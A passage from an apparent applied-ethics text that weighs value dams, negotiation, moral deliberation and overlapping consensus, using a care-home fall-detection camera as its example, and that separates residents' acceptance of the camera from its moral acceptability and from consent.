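| Value dams and flows | Can block a feature if there are enough of them | Have no effect | Have no effect |
| Negotiation | Get what they have the power to bargain for | Depend on someone bargaining for them | Have nothing to offer |
| Moral deliberation | Can persuade the others if they have a good reason | Depend on someone raising their concerns | Can't correct whoever speaks for them |
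| Overlapping consensus | Can withhold their agreement | May bear the costs of an agreement among others | May bear the costs too |

A *value dam* is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, so designers leave it out. A *value flow* is a feature that most stakeholders want, so designers usually include it. Leaving out dams protects minorities better than a majority vote does, but designers have to decide how many people must object before a feature counts as a dam. Past projects have used a threshold of roughly 7 to 10%. Among forty residents, that would be three or four people, so a single resident who turned to the wall every night couldn't block the camera.

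The result also depends on how the team groups people. Suppose it surveys forty residents, forty relatives and ten nurses, and four nurses strongly object. They are 40% of the nurses but 4.4% of everyone surveyed. And if some people strongly oppose having a camera while others strongly oppose having none, the method rules out both options.

A more basic problem is that a dam measures how strongly people oppose a feature, not whether their opposition is fitting. If four residents shared Katherine's outrage, they could stop the home from installing a screen that shows photographs of residents with their partners, including same-sex partners. Dams are more useful for identifying which features a team needs to discuss before going ahead.

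Negotiation lets people show how much something matters to them by what they give up for it. A resident who hates the camera might agree to a nurse looking in every hour instead. But Van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised groups or future generations. Families have a lot of power here. Nine of the ten adult children in Berridge and Wetle's study were confident they could persuade their mothers to accept monitoring, and one said they could get their mother to do anything they wanted. If a mother gives in to pressure, the team learns little from her agreement about what she thinks of the camera.

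Moral deliberation is the only one of the four procedures designed to examine whether a reaction is fitting. The engineer could be the only person to object and still change everyone's mind. However, confident speakers may dominate, and residents with dementia may be unable to take part. The team could appoint someone to speak for future residents, but those residents won't be there to correct her if she gets their concerns wrong. That is another reason to prefer a camera that staff can easily remove.

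Deliberation may also end without agreement about values. Van de Poel suggests that stakeholders could then look for what the political philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different moral views agree on some things, in this case a set of design requirements. For example, the detector might speak to the resident after a possible fall and show a nurse the picture only if the resident doesn't answer. The mother could accept this because hardly anyone would see her undressed, the daughter because a serious fall would still bring help, and the nurses because they would have fewer false alarms to check. This would also meet the version of public justification that lets each person have her own reason for accepting the design.

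Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce that lasts only while it suits each side. If the manager agrees to the requirement only because it saves nursing time, he may abandon it when nurses become cheaper or the software improves. The team could test his commitment by asking whether he would keep the requirement if it cost the home money.

A sincere agreement can still be unfair to people outside it. Everyone now in the home might agree to sell records of residents' movements at night in return for lower fees, which might raise insurance costs for later residents.

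### Acceptance and acceptability

Suppose two care homes install the same camera, and 36 of the 40 residents in each home accept it. In one home, the residents know who can see the pictures and can switch the camera off. In the other, they can't switch it off, and the manager has falsely told them that only nurses can see the pictures. The second arrangement isn't morally acceptable, even though just as many residents accept it. A count of reactions leaves out what people knew and what alternatives they had.

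It also leaves out whether people judged independently. If most of the 36 were copying a popular neighbour, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that the camera was acceptable.

Low acceptance doesn't show that a technology is unacceptable either, but the reasons behind it can help designers improve the technology. Correljé, Cuppen and colleagues write that people often ignore the values behind public resistance to shale gas, and propose using the variety of values as a starting point for redesigning the technology. If the four residents who reject the camera all mention strangers watching, the team has a specific problem to address, which is more useful than knowing only that 10% said no.

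Acceptance can matter more directly, because consent can change what is acceptable. It may be fine to film a resident who freely agrees and wrong to film her neighbour who doesn't. The other 39 residents can't consent on the neighbour's behalf, however many of them like the camera. So where the home can offer a choice for each room, it has little need to find out what the majority wants. It still has to protect visitors and nurses, whom the cameras would also film.

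If the mother understands the choice, her daughter's relief doesn't entitle the daughter to overrule her about her own bedroom. If the mother has advanced dementia, the daughter may have to decide for her. Berridge and Wetle cite a study of 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and their caregivers, in which the caregivers consistently underestimated how much the people they cared for valued autonomy, control and safety, among other things. This finding gives the daughter a good reason to ask her mother about the camera while her mother can still answer. It doesn't show that she should refuse the camera, because the caregivers underestimated the importance of safety too.
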